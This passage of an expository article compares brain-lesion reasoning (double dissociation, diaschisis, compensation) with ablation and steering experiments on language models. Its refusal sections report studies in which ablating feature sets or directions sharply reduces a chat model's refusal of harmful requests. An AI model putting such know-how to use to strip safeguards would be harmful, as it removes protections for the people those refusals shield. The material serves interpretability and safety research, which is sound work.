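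Plaut damaged a network that he and Shallice had trained to go from a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. One pathway carried activity from the letters to the units that represented meaning. A set of clean-up units exchanged activity with the meaning units and pulled a rough pattern toward the nearest meaning the network had learned. The network used both parts for every word. Damaging the pathway from the letters mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, while damaging the connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired its reading of concrete ones. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, which gave the clean-up units more information to use, so reading those words depended more on the clean-up units.

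Two parts of the network therefore contributed to both kinds of word in different proportions, but neither kind had its own store. A neuropsychologist could correctly conclude that the two patients had damage to different parts of the network, but would be wrong to name those parts after the words the patients couldn't read. Because Plaut's lesions removed connections at random, damage to either site could produce either deficit, although the two sites usually produced different ones.

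Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a smaller network and a simpler task. The network had eight inputs, sixteen hidden units and eight outputs. It learned to copy eight-digit strings of zeros and ones, except that it had to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. The copying rule applied to 224 of the 256 possible strings. The other 32 were exceptions, which Bullinaria and Chater presented twice as often during training. They then damaged the trained network in various ways and counted its errors. The table gives some of the strongest dissociations they found in one typical network.

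| Damage | Errors on regular strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Damage spread over the whole network hurt the exceptions more, as would be expected if the rule and the exceptions share a resource and the exceptions need more of it. The reverse pattern appeared only when Bullinaria and Chater removed particular units or connections. They describe the double dissociations as quite weak, especially the half in which the network lost the rule. They also found that the crucial units had no separately identifiable function, so nobody could have inferred the network's organization from the errors.

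Their network had only twice as many hidden units as it needed, so a single unit could have a large effect. Shallice had already objected to even smaller demonstrations on these grounds in 1988, arguing that nobody had produced a strong double dissociation in a network that spreads its processing over many units, each with little influence. Language models are far larger, but they don't all meet that condition. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues damaged Gemma-2B by ablating a few dozen units.

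Juola and Plunkett (2000) obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, they argue that these came from selecting cases in the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 ablations of a model. On average, they harm tasks A and B equally, but the difference between the two losses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 23 ablations will then hurt A at least 10 points more than B, and about 23 will do the opposite. A paper that describes only one of each will appear to show a double dissociation.

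Directional ablation is vulnerable to this problem because researchers often compare many candidate directions and keep the one with the most specific effect. If the differences between the chosen ablations are due to chance in the test questions, they will shrink when the researcher uses new questions. Differences that persist are real, but the researcher may still have found two unusual lesions of one mechanism.

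### Weighing the explanations

Davies thinks that critics of double dissociation often attack a claim few neuropsychologists make, that it provides conclusive proof. He remarks that nobody writes similar papers questioning what reaction times, or data in general, can show. Teuber did call double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". But by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz was writing about its logical insufficiency, and he later described the argument as pragmatic "but no less valuable for that". On Davies's account, a network like Plaut's adds a possible explanation, and researchers must still decide which explanation fits the rest of the evidence and explains the most.

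Bullinaria and Chater put the same idea in a form that is easy to quantify. A result favors a theory to the extent that the theory predicts it and rival theories don't. Suppose a double dissociation has an 80% chance of appearing if two abilities have separate mechanisms and a 20% chance if they share one. Observing it multiplies the odds of separate mechanisms by four. But if the researcher searched hundreds of directions to find the pattern, it might have had an 80% chance of appearing even with a shared mechanism, in which case observing it would leave the odds unchanged.

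When neuropsychologists argue from a double dissociation between two patients, they must assume that both brains had the same organization before the damage. Caramazza called this the universality assumption. Researchers who study models can often avoid it by applying both ablations to the same model, but they need it if they take half of the double dissociation from one model and half from another.

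### Two kinds of refusal

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) report a double dissociation within refusal. Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests, but it also declines certain questions about itself, such as what hidden instructions its developer has given it. Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. They found one set of features that were more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions, and another that were more active on questions about the model itself. They then ablated each set. Each feature has its own direction, so this removed many directions at once instead of a single refusal direction.

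| Condition | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Harm features ablated | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features ablated | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed nothing, and the model never refused ordinary questions. The scores cross on both tasks, so a weaker general tendency to refuse can't alone explain the results. However, the sample was small, with 20 prompts of each kind. The rates of 55% and 95% correspond to 11 and 19 refusals, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%, and 19 out of 20 with one as low as 75%. The evidence that each ablation impaired its own kind of refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it spared the other.

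These percentages come from a program that looked for typical refusal wording. Khindkar and Povarova also had another language model judge whether each answer was a formal refusal, a softer deflection, or neither. The intact model gave 13 formal refusals and 7 deflections to the 20 questions about itself. With the self-reference features ablated, it gave 8 formal refusals, 10 deflections and 2 answers that were neither. By the judge's count, it still avoided 18 of the 20 questions, so the fall from 100% to 35% mostly reflects a change in wording.

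The judge also rated each answer's compliance with the request from 0 to 5. Ablating the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). Ablating the self-reference features raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55), hardly more than the 0.05 from ablating the harm features. On this measure, only half of the double dissociation remains. Whether the two kinds of refusal doubly dissociate therefore depends on whether "refusal" means refusing in a certain style or withholding what the user asked for.

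Khindkar and Povarova's main finding is the difference in style. They added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests while the model was answering questions about itself. The model's use of phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while adding random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.1 and 2.2. The model still refused most of the questions, but it described them as dangerous. The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect.

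They also asked whether the model has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that trigger a common one. They favor separate circuits because the two feature sets had their effects at different depths in the network. But at a late layer, ablating the harm features also raised compliance with questions about the model, by 0.65 (0.05 to 1.35). Two detectors that trigger a common circuit could produce the same results, because ablations would have separate effects before the signals merge and shared effects afterward.

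### Eleven directions and one decision

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of a common mechanism in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They studied 11 categories of prompt that models decline or should decline, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions that treat the model as human, and requests too incomplete to answer. In each of three models, they computed a difference-in-means direction for every category. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, so the directions overlap but are clearly different.

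Steering along them nevertheless had almost the same effect. The researchers built a test in which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised both rates to at least 92%. The other two models gave similar results with a few exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed how often Qwen-7B refused. The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction for humanizing questions made the models stress that they were not human, and some of the safety directions made them warn of harm. Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions act as one control knob for whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses.

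At rates near 100%, a ceiling effect would hide many differences between directions. The team also tried weaker steering and found the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts, although refusals rose more gradually with some of the non-safety directions. The overlap between directions explains part of the similarity. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, moving 10 units along one also moves the activation 5 units along the other. Strong steering along any of them therefore also produces a large change along their shared component.

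Ablation separated the categories better than steering did. When the researchers ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped giving safety refusals but still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. This result is compatible with the steering results. Similar effects under steering suggest that the directions lead to a common decision, while different effects under ablation suggest that the model can reach that decision by more than one route.

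The team's own analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this picture. They found a small core of features active across many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. A double dissociation between two kinds of refusal could come entirely from that tail, so it would not show that the model lacks a common core.

### Do lesioned models have aphasia?

Neurology's classic pair of opposite syndromes comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If damage to different parts of a language model produced the same two syndromes, the model's language might be organized something like a person's. Four studies from 2026 tested versions of this idea and reached different conclusions.

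*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* claims that targeted damage reproduces the human aphasia syndromes. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) reports that damaged models make errors resembling those of stroke patients. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* finds individual symptoms in damaged models but not the human syndromes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) finds that damage can produce a convincing syndrome on one prompt, but the syndrome almost never carries over to another. The four teams damaged different things and scored the results differently.

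| Study | What the team damaged | How they scored the output |
|---|---|---|
| *Component-Level Lesioning* | Up to 2% of the experts or neuron groups, chosen for their role in imitating patients | An overall severity score from a clinical test |
| Fridriksson and colleagues | Weights in one layer at a time, with random noise | Types of error in naming pictures and completing sentences |
| *Artificial Aphasias* | One weight matrix at a time, partly or wholly set to zero | A checklist of 21 symptoms |
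| *Language Impairment as a Lens* | Attention heads, chosen by searching for the target syndrome | A classifier trained on patients' speech and broken model output |

The kind of damage may also matter. *On simulating neural damage in connectionist networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) notes that modelers have removed units, removed connections and added noise, often assuming without testing that these methods have equivalent effects. The effects differed in Bullinaria and Chater's network, where noise hurt performance on the exceptions most, while removing a particular connection hurt performance only on the rule.

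*Component-Level Lesioning* trained models on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked components by how much they contributed to that training. It then replaced the weights of the top-ranked components in the original models with random ones. This lowered scores on the Western Aphasia Battery more than damaging the same number of randomly chosen components did. The main result is reported as the Aphasia Quotient, a single number from 0 to 100 that combines tests of speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. A lower quotient shows that a model got worse, but not whether its deficits resemble those of Broca's or Wernicke's patients. A double dissociation would require one lesion to impair fluency and spare comprehension, and the other to do the reverse. In the dense model, the quotients after the two kinds of lesion converged as the damage grew. In a model divided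 into experts, the Wernicke lesions lowered the quotient faster, but damage to a shared resource would also produce a difference in severity.

Fridriksson and colleagues compared errors rather than overall severity. Using data from 214 stroke patients who named pictures and 184 who completed sentences, they fitted equations that predict the location of a patient's brain damage from the kinds of error the patient makes. For each way of damaging a 13-billion-parameter model, they entered the model's errors into these equations to predict a human lesion. They then compared the predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The match was closer than the average match with five random patients in 67% of conditions for naming and 68% for sentence completion. The median gain in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08.

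This is weak evidence about the model's organization. The predicted lesion depends only on the errors, and the team chose the five patients for having similar errors. If the equations work for people, a randomly generated set of errors within the human range would also tend to match. The finding that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different sets of brain regions is also weak evidence, because the equations already contained that pattern. The study does establish that a damaged model makes a broadly human mixture of errors, with some exceptions. Errors of sound were much rarer in the model than in patients, which is unsurprising because the model chooses tokens and never has to assemble a word's sounds.

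*Artificial Aphasias* damaged each of seven types of weight matrix at every layer of five small models, rather than searching for lesions that looked human, and used another language model to check the outputs for symptoms. Every symptom on the checklist appeared, but in very different proportions from the human samples. Repetitive loops occurred in 43% of the models' outputs and 11% of the human samples, while trouble finding words occurred in 0.3% of the models' outputs and 22% of the human samples. Symptoms also clustered less in the models. In a smaller set of texts that speech specialists had labeled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 from models. The main analyses always selected the most probable next token, which encourages loops, but the broad difference between damaging attention and damaging MLP layers remained in smaller follow-up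 tests with a setting that discourages them.

Neither approach rules out that some rare lesion would produce a true syndrome, so *Language Impairment as a Lens* looked for one. It trained a classifier to recognize several kinds of aphasia and, as a separate category, the garbled output of a broken model. It then searched for sets of attention heads whose removal would make a model retell *Cinderella*, or explain how to make a sandwich, in the style of a chosen syndrome. Across 11 models, the search succeeded in 15 of 22 attempts for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

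When the lesioned models answered other prompts, their language was generally worse, but the intended syndrome appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. Without this test, the lesions would have made a persuasive double dissociation. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task also shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. This result fits Juola and Plunkett's warning well, because a search through many lesions found cases that were extreme on the prompt used for optimization but not on others.

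The team had more success with steering, in which they computed difference-in-means directions between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts and added them to intact models. On prompts not used to choose the settings, at least one of two experts identified Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered toward it, but in only 13 of 77 steered toward Wernicke's. For Wernicke's aphasia, the figures were 44 of 77 and 9 of 76. Each direction therefore produced its own syndrome more often than the other. However, the two directions were very similar, with a typical cosine of 0.79 to 0.90, so most of each direction represents what the two kinds of patient share, and only a small part separates them. The result also shows only that the models can imitate both styles, which they could have learned from text, and not that their normal language depends on two mechanisms that the syndromes reveal.

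The team then tried directional ablation as a treatment, removing the direction for a syndrome from models that already had the matching lesion. The syndrome disappeared in 53 of 54 cases, but in 52 of those the model produced garbled text instead of normal text. Removing a random direction eliminated the syndrome almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases.

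## Diaschisis: remote effects of local damage

The locality assumption is that undamaged parts keep working as before. Neurologists have had reason to doubt it since 1875, when Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard proposed that some of the harm from a brain lesion occurs away from the lesion. Carrera and Tononi (2014) write in *Diaschisis* that his colleagues reacted with condescension or, at best, polite indifference.

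The idea gained respect when the neurologist Constantin von Monakow took it up and named it diaschisis, from Greek words for "across" and "split". Under his 1914 definition, a lesion makes an undamaged region elsewhere stop responding by cutting its connections with the damaged area, and the loss fades with time. Carrera and Tononi use a broader definition that also covers regions that become overactive after losing an inhibiting input. They still require that the remote change correlate with behavior and tend to disappear.

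One of their examples is a patient who developed severe amnesia after a stroke in the left anterior thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Scans showed that the posterior cingulate cortex, which receives connections from the damaged part of the thalamus, was using less glucose than normal, although the stroke had not damaged it. The scans suggest that memory may have failed because the cingulate cortex had lost this input. From the lesion and the symptom alone, a neurologist might have concluded that the thalamus stores or retrieves memories.

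Remote changes don't always matter. Damage to one side of the cerebrum often lowers metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum, but nobody has tied this to definite symptoms. Carrera and Tononi distinguish several types of diaschisis by the kind of change that occurs away from the lesion.

| Type | Change in undamaged areas |
|---|---|
| At rest | Metabolism falls even without a task or stimulus |
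| Functional | The response to a task or stimulus is abnormal |
| Dynamic (a subtype of functional) | The response is abnormal in some tasks but not in others |
| Connectional | The coupling between two areas of a network changes |
| Connectomal | The organization of the brain's connections as a whole changes |

Dynamic diaschisis is the type most relevant to language models. Cathy Price and colleagues described it in 2001 in four patients with damage to Broca's area. When the patients read, an undamaged region in the lower temporal lobe was less active than normal. In one patient, the same region became active during a task about meaning, so it could apparently still work except when a task relied on input from Broca's area. After an ablation, a component of a language model may likewise fail on some prompts and work normally on others, so a researcher who sees it fail on one kind of prompt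 can't tell whether it has stopped working altogether.

### Brief silencing and permanent damage

Remote effects can make a region look necessary when it isn't. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015) by comparing two ways of disabling the motor cortex. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat learned its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had already found that rats could still perform the sequence after permanent damage to the motor cortex. But when the team injected the region in five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, it severely disrupted their timing and movements. The drug affected a much smaller volume of cortex than the permanent lesions had destroyed.

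One rat performed badly under the lowest dose of muscimol, but ten days after the team destroyed its motor cortex, it performed as well as ever. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* traces the discovery to an accident. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, had damaged one animal's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy the area completely to see what would happen.

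The lesioned rats probably did not relearn the task with other parts of the brain, because they had no chance to practice between the lesion and the test, and they used the same individual movements as before. To find out what had happened instead, Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better known. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which probably generates the timing of the song.

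The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but produced something like the babbling of young finches, or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

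The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side in four birds. Activity in HVC dropped at once. The birds resumed singing after an hour or so, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third. HVC's activity initially changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif. In a computer model of HVC, many neurons could not reach their firing threshold without Nif's input, and they recovered once each neuron adjusted its own excitability.

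Permanent lesions therefore had an immediate effect similar to that of the drug, but earlier researchers had missed it because they tested the animals days later. Otchy and colleagues call a circuit "instructive" if it supplies information essential to a behavior, and "permissive" if the behavior needs the circuit's activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. Nif and the motor cortex seem to be permissive for these skills. A researcher who had only silenced them would probably have concluded that they were instructive.

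The size of a remote effect also depends on the disturbance. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) used light to disturb the endings of Nif's neurons in HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time. This changed HVC's activity in anesthetized birds but had no measurable effect on the songs of four singing birds.

Directional ablation resembles the drug more than the lesion, because researchers test the model immediately and it never adjusts. A direction could also be permissive, meaning that later layers work properly only when the activations have roughly their usual component along r̂, even though that component carries no information about the task. Ablating r̂ would then make the model fail the task, just as silencing Nif made the finches babble.

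### When a second lesion helps

Damage to one region can disturb another, and further damage can sometimes undo the disturbance. James Sprague reported the classic case in 1966, revisited in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function* (Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues, 2019). Cats that had lost a large area of visual cortex on one side stopped responding to things on the opposite side. They began to respond again after Sprague removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side. This midbrain structure helps animals turn toward what they see. Similar cases in people are rare. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) cites a patient who ignored the left side of space after damage to the right parietal lobe, until a second lesion in the left frontal lobe reversed the problem.

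These paradoxical lesion effects have two main explanations. One is competition between regions that inhibit each other. Damage to one region lets the other suppress what remains, and a second lesion can remove that suppression. The other explanation is that the second lesion makes nearby tissue more plastic, so the brain relearns the lost function. Sajid and colleagues simulated relearning in a model that repeats words. The intact model repeated 95% of words correctly, and one lesion reduced this to 62%. A mild second lesion raised it to 84.5%, while a severe one lowered it to 34%. Their model kept learning throughout, so this mechanism can't operate in a language model with fixed weights.

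Competition can produce paradoxical effects. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found one in a network that had only 19 neurons and did not learn during the experiment. They had evolved the network to play *Space Invaders*, and it scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and connection individually, and later removed them in combinations.

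Removing one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection, yet removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did almost no harm. The neuron produced the action "do nothing". Another neuron excited it, and its self-connection inhibited it. Without the self-connection, its output outweighed those for the other actions, and the player mostly stood still. Cutting the exciting input alone made little difference, but cutting it together with the self-connection restored the score, because nothing then excited the neuron.

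Anyone who removed only the self-connection would conclude that it was essential for playing the game. That conclusion is true of the intact network but misleading about what the connection does. A direction in a language model could play the same role, for example by keeping a multilingual model from switching to French. If researchers ablated it and gave the model a grammar test that accepts only English answers, the score would collapse even though the model's grammar was fine. Ablating a second direction that drives the French might restore the score.

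Such effects undermine double dissociations too. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the network connecting the thalamus and the cortex, then applied each of the usual inferences from lesions to the results. All of them, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. In a simple network that reproduced paradoxical recovery, they could still work out which structures contributed to which functions, but only with a more formal method. They argued that knowing the connections is necessary for such inferences but not enough.

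Fakhar and Hilgetag's remedy is to lesion many combinations of parts and calculate how much each part adds to performance, averaged over the combinations. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory. They found that the "do nothing" neuron had the highest Shapley value in the network, and they traced its importance to the self-connection. But the number of combinations doubles with each added part, so 20 directions have about a million. They sampled 1,000 orderings of the parts instead of testing every combination. They also caution that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

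### How an ablation spreads through a model

In a transformer, an ablation can affect parts that have nothing to do with the target behavior by at least three routes. The most direct is that *later layers lose an input*. For example, an MLP neuron might add the components along two directions and output any excess over 5. If the components are 4 along r̂ and 3 along another direction, the neuron outputs 2. If the second component rises to 4, it outputs 3. With r̂ ablated, the sums are 3 and 4, so the output is 0 in both cases and no longer reflects the change in the second component, even though the ablation did not alter that component. The simulated HVC neurons failed for much the same reason when they lost Nif's input.

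An ablation can also *shift attention*. An attention head scores each token in the context by comparing the query, a vector computed at the current position, with the key, a vector computed at that token. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix information from the tokens. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If an ablation lowers the first score by 2, the weights become equal, and the head mixes in much more information from the second token. If it lowers both scores by 2, the weights stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

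Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that shifts like these can explain why steering harms unrelated abilities. They added steering vectors only to the queries. On tests of mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, attention was normally concentrated on a few tokens, with fewer than 30 receiving 80% of it when the context was about 250 tokens long. The stronger the steering, the more attention it drew away from those tokens. To test whether this caused the harm, they removed the parts of the steering vectors that moved attention from the important tokens to the rest. The losses on other tasks became five to seven times smaller, while steering kept more than 95% of its intended effect.

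They chose the queries partly because changing them can affect the model only through the attention scores. A change to the residual stream, such as directional ablation, also alters the keys, the information that heads carry between tokens, and the MLP outputs, so attention shifts may matter less. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered the residual streams of three models while holding every attention score at its unsteered value. Steering performance fell by only 8.83%, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in attention scores. But they were measuring the intended effect of steering, and attention shifts could still account for a larger share of the side effects.

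The third route is *rescaling by normalization*. The attention and MLP parts of each layer receive a normalized copy of the residual stream, which the model makes by dividing the vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the model divides by the vector's length, 5, so the layer receives (0.6, 0.8). If researchers ablate the first direction, the stream becomes (0, 4), its length falls to 4, and the layer receives (0, 1). The layer now receives 1 instead of 0.8 for the second component, although that component is still 4 in the stream.

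Real models use slightly different measures of size and then apply learned scaling factors, but the principle is the same. If the ablated component makes up a fraction f of the vector's squared length, normalization multiplies everything else by about

1 / √(1 − f)

In the example, f is 9/25, or 0.36, and the factor is 1.25. If f is only 0.01, the factor is about 1.005, which will rarely matter. Researchers can calculate f for every token and layer, and it may vary a great deal.

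A factor of 1.25 would preserve the proportions between the remaining components, but it could push neurons past their thresholds, and it would sharpen attention. Suppose the two scores of 2 and 0 did not depend on the ablated direction. If the ablation enlarges both the queries and the keys by a factor of 1.25, the scores grow by a factor of 1.56, to about 3.1 and 0, and the weights change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.96 and 0.04. This would happen even if no attention head or MLP neuron used the direction, so a change in behavior after ablation doesn't prove that any component was using the information along r̂.

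### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Two orthogonal directions can still affect each other through later layers, although researchers often treat them as independent because subtracting the component along one leaves the component along the other unchanged. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They took the difference-in-means direction for refusal and found a second direction, orthogonal to it, that also affected refusal. On 128 harmful instructions, they measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations at the last prompt token at every layer, then repeated the measurement for each direction while ablating the other.

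Ablating either direction reduced the activations' cosine similarity with the other in later layers. Cosine similarity divides the component along a direction by the length of the whole vector, so ablation by itself would have raised it, just as 0.8 became 1.0 in the example. The drop must therefore come from what the later layers added after the ablation changed their inputs. They might have added less along the measured direction, or more along others.

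Because orthogonality does not guarantee independence, Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if ablating one never changes how strongly the activations express the other. At every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

Here "x without μ" is the activation at that layer when researchers ablate μ throughout the model, so it includes any effects that have built up in earlier layers. Cosine similarity is a suitable measure because it is close to what a layer receives after normalization. But it divides by the activation's length, which ablation changes, so two orthogonal directions that are both present in the activations can't satisfy the equations exactly unless something offsets this rescaling. In practice, researchers have to decide how small a change to treat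 as zero.

Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that nearly meet the criterion and still affect refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, one of these and the difference-in-means direction barely changed each other's expression. Each model they examined had several such directions, although those found later had weaker effects. Ablating several together affected refusal more than ablating one, so they concluded that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

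That conclusion goes further than the criterion supports. Representationally independent directions don't influence each other, but they may still contribute to the same decision. If a later component adds up their signals and the model refuses when the total is high enough, removing two directions will have more effect than removing one, even though a single mechanism makes the decision. Joad and colleagues' steering results, in which 11 different directions acted like a single control, fit this possibility. They also tested independence only at the last token of harmful prompts, so the directions might interact elsewhere. They acknowledge that they found all their directions by aiming for the same outputs, which may have made fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

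The criterion also doesn't test for effects on other abilities. Ablating either of two refusal directions can leave the other unaffected but disrupt an unrelated ability, such as arithmetic. To detect that kind of diaschisis, researchers would have to measure directions or components that the model uses for arithmetic, on prompts that require it.

### No swelling and no recovery

After a stroke, an undamaged region can fail for several reasons besides lost input. The brain may swell, or the tissue around the lesion may receive enough blood to survive but too little to work. According to Carrera and Tononi, researchers in the decades after von Monakow attributed too many symptoms to diaschisis and neglected these alternatives. In a language model with fixed weights, however, a later layer can behave differently on the same text after an ablation only because its inputs have changed.

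Researchers can also trace those changes exactly. The residual stream is a sum, so the difference between the intact and ablated streams at any layer equals the changes in all earlier updates minus everything the ablation removed, and researchers can compute each of these vectors. Both versions of the model must receive the same text, because once the ablated model generates a different word, any later difference may be due to that word. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the steered and unsteered models identical responses and comparing their predictions for each next token.

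To find out which remote changes affected the behavior, researchers working with a model can leave the ablation in place and restore one remote component to its normal activity. If this also restores the behavior, the ablation probably worked at least partly by disturbing that component. A complete list of changes isn't enough to establish this, just as finding reduced metabolism in the cerebellum doesn't explain a patient's symptoms. Otchy and colleagues had no comparable way to restore HVC's exact normal activity while Nif was silent. The test is less informative toward the end of the network, because a late component's output may already contain the intact model's answer, and restoring the whole stream after the last layer would bring back any behavior.

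Cheng and colleagues used a related method to find the connections that carry the effects of steering. They steered each model while holding most of its connections at their unsteered values. Letting only 8 to 11% of the connections after the steered layer respond reproduced about 85% of the effect, while the remaining connections on their own reproduced almost none of it. Remote effects can therefore be concentrated in a fairly small part of a model, which makes them easier to study than the effects of a stroke.

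The last part of von Monakow's definition, that the loss fades with time, has no counterpart in a frozen model. Later components may offset some of an ablation's effect within a single run, which researchers call self-repair, but the model does not recover over repeated runs. This makes experiments easy to repeat but removes a useful source of evidence. Otchy and colleagues could tell that Nif was permissive because the finches recovered their songs without it. An ablated model provides only the kind of evidence available in the first hours after the finches' lesions, when permissive and instructive inputs look the same.

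## Compensation and self-repair after ablation

An ablated model doesn't recover from one run to the next, but it may show little deficit from the start. Patients can also perform normally after losing brain tissue. Researchers call both compensation, a word that covers three different processes.

With *redundancy*, two parts did the same work before the damage, and when one is lost the other keeps working as before. With *rebalancing*, the surviving parts contribute differently as soon as the damage alters their inputs. *Reorganization* requires learning, which changes the connections among the surviving parts.

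Suppose a model gives the right answer if that answer's score is at least 2, and attention head A adds 3 to the score. If head B also adds 3, the two heads are redundant, and ablating A lowers the score from 6 to 3, which is still enough. If B adds nothing until A is ablated and then adds 3, the model has rebalanced. If B adds 3 only after further training, the model has reorganized. The model ends up giving the same answer in all three cases, so researchers have to measure B's contribution before and after the ablation to know what happened. A model with frozen weights can show redundancy and rebalancing but not reorganization.

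### Compensation in the brain

People can read a familiar word aloud by recognizing the whole word or by applying rules that turn spelling into sound. According to *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* (2018), how much someone uses each strategy depends on teaching, practice and skill. Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy for cases like this, where structurally different systems can produce the same output. *A Computational Neural Model for Mapping Degenerate Neural Architectures* (2022) gives memory as another example. Some memory tasks can draw on either of two separate systems, and patients with damage to one may use the other.

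Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, pointed out that brain scans and lesion studies can both miss degeneracy. If a healthy reader uses both systems at once, a scan shows activity in both but can't show that either alone would be enough. If a patient has lost only one, the other may keep performance normal, leaving no deficit to study. They proposed alternating between lesion studies and scans of healthy people and patients. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls the idea's effect on brain mapping a "conceptual mourning", because researchers had hoped to find the areas that are necessary and sufficient for each behavior, and there may be none.

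Degeneracy can lead to either redundancy or rebalancing. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) uses the example of lifting a cup, which most people can do with either hand. Redundancy is like lifting the cup with both hands, so that if one is injured, the other is already holding it. In rebalancing, the person lifts the cup with only the right hand and has to switch to the left after injuring the right.

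Rebalancing is hard to observe in patients, because doctors usually test them days or months after the injury, when they have had time to learn. Sprague's cats, which began to respond to one side again after a second lesion, may be an example of rebalancing, if the second lesion worked by ending a competition between regions. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) argue in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* that a brain could switch systems instantly if both were equally good at the task, but would need time to relearn if it had strongly preferred the damaged one. They simulated word repetition with a preferred system and a less practiced alternative. When they disconnected the preferred system completely, the model switched to the alternative. Partial damage to both systems had a much worse long-term effect, and made it harder for the model to identify which would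 work better. The simulation shows how such recovery could work, but not how often it happens in patients.

Most patients with impairments after brain damage improve over time, and relearning probably accounts for much of this. But improvement alone doesn't prove reorganization. The extra right-hemisphere activity that Fischer-Baum and Campana discuss, for example, may come from a reading system that was there before the damage. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein observed that damage has direct effects and also provokes a reaction from the whole organism. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* (2014) describes the result as a mixture that researchers can hardly separate. They can at least rule out learning in a language model with fixed weights.

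### Backup heads in GPT-2

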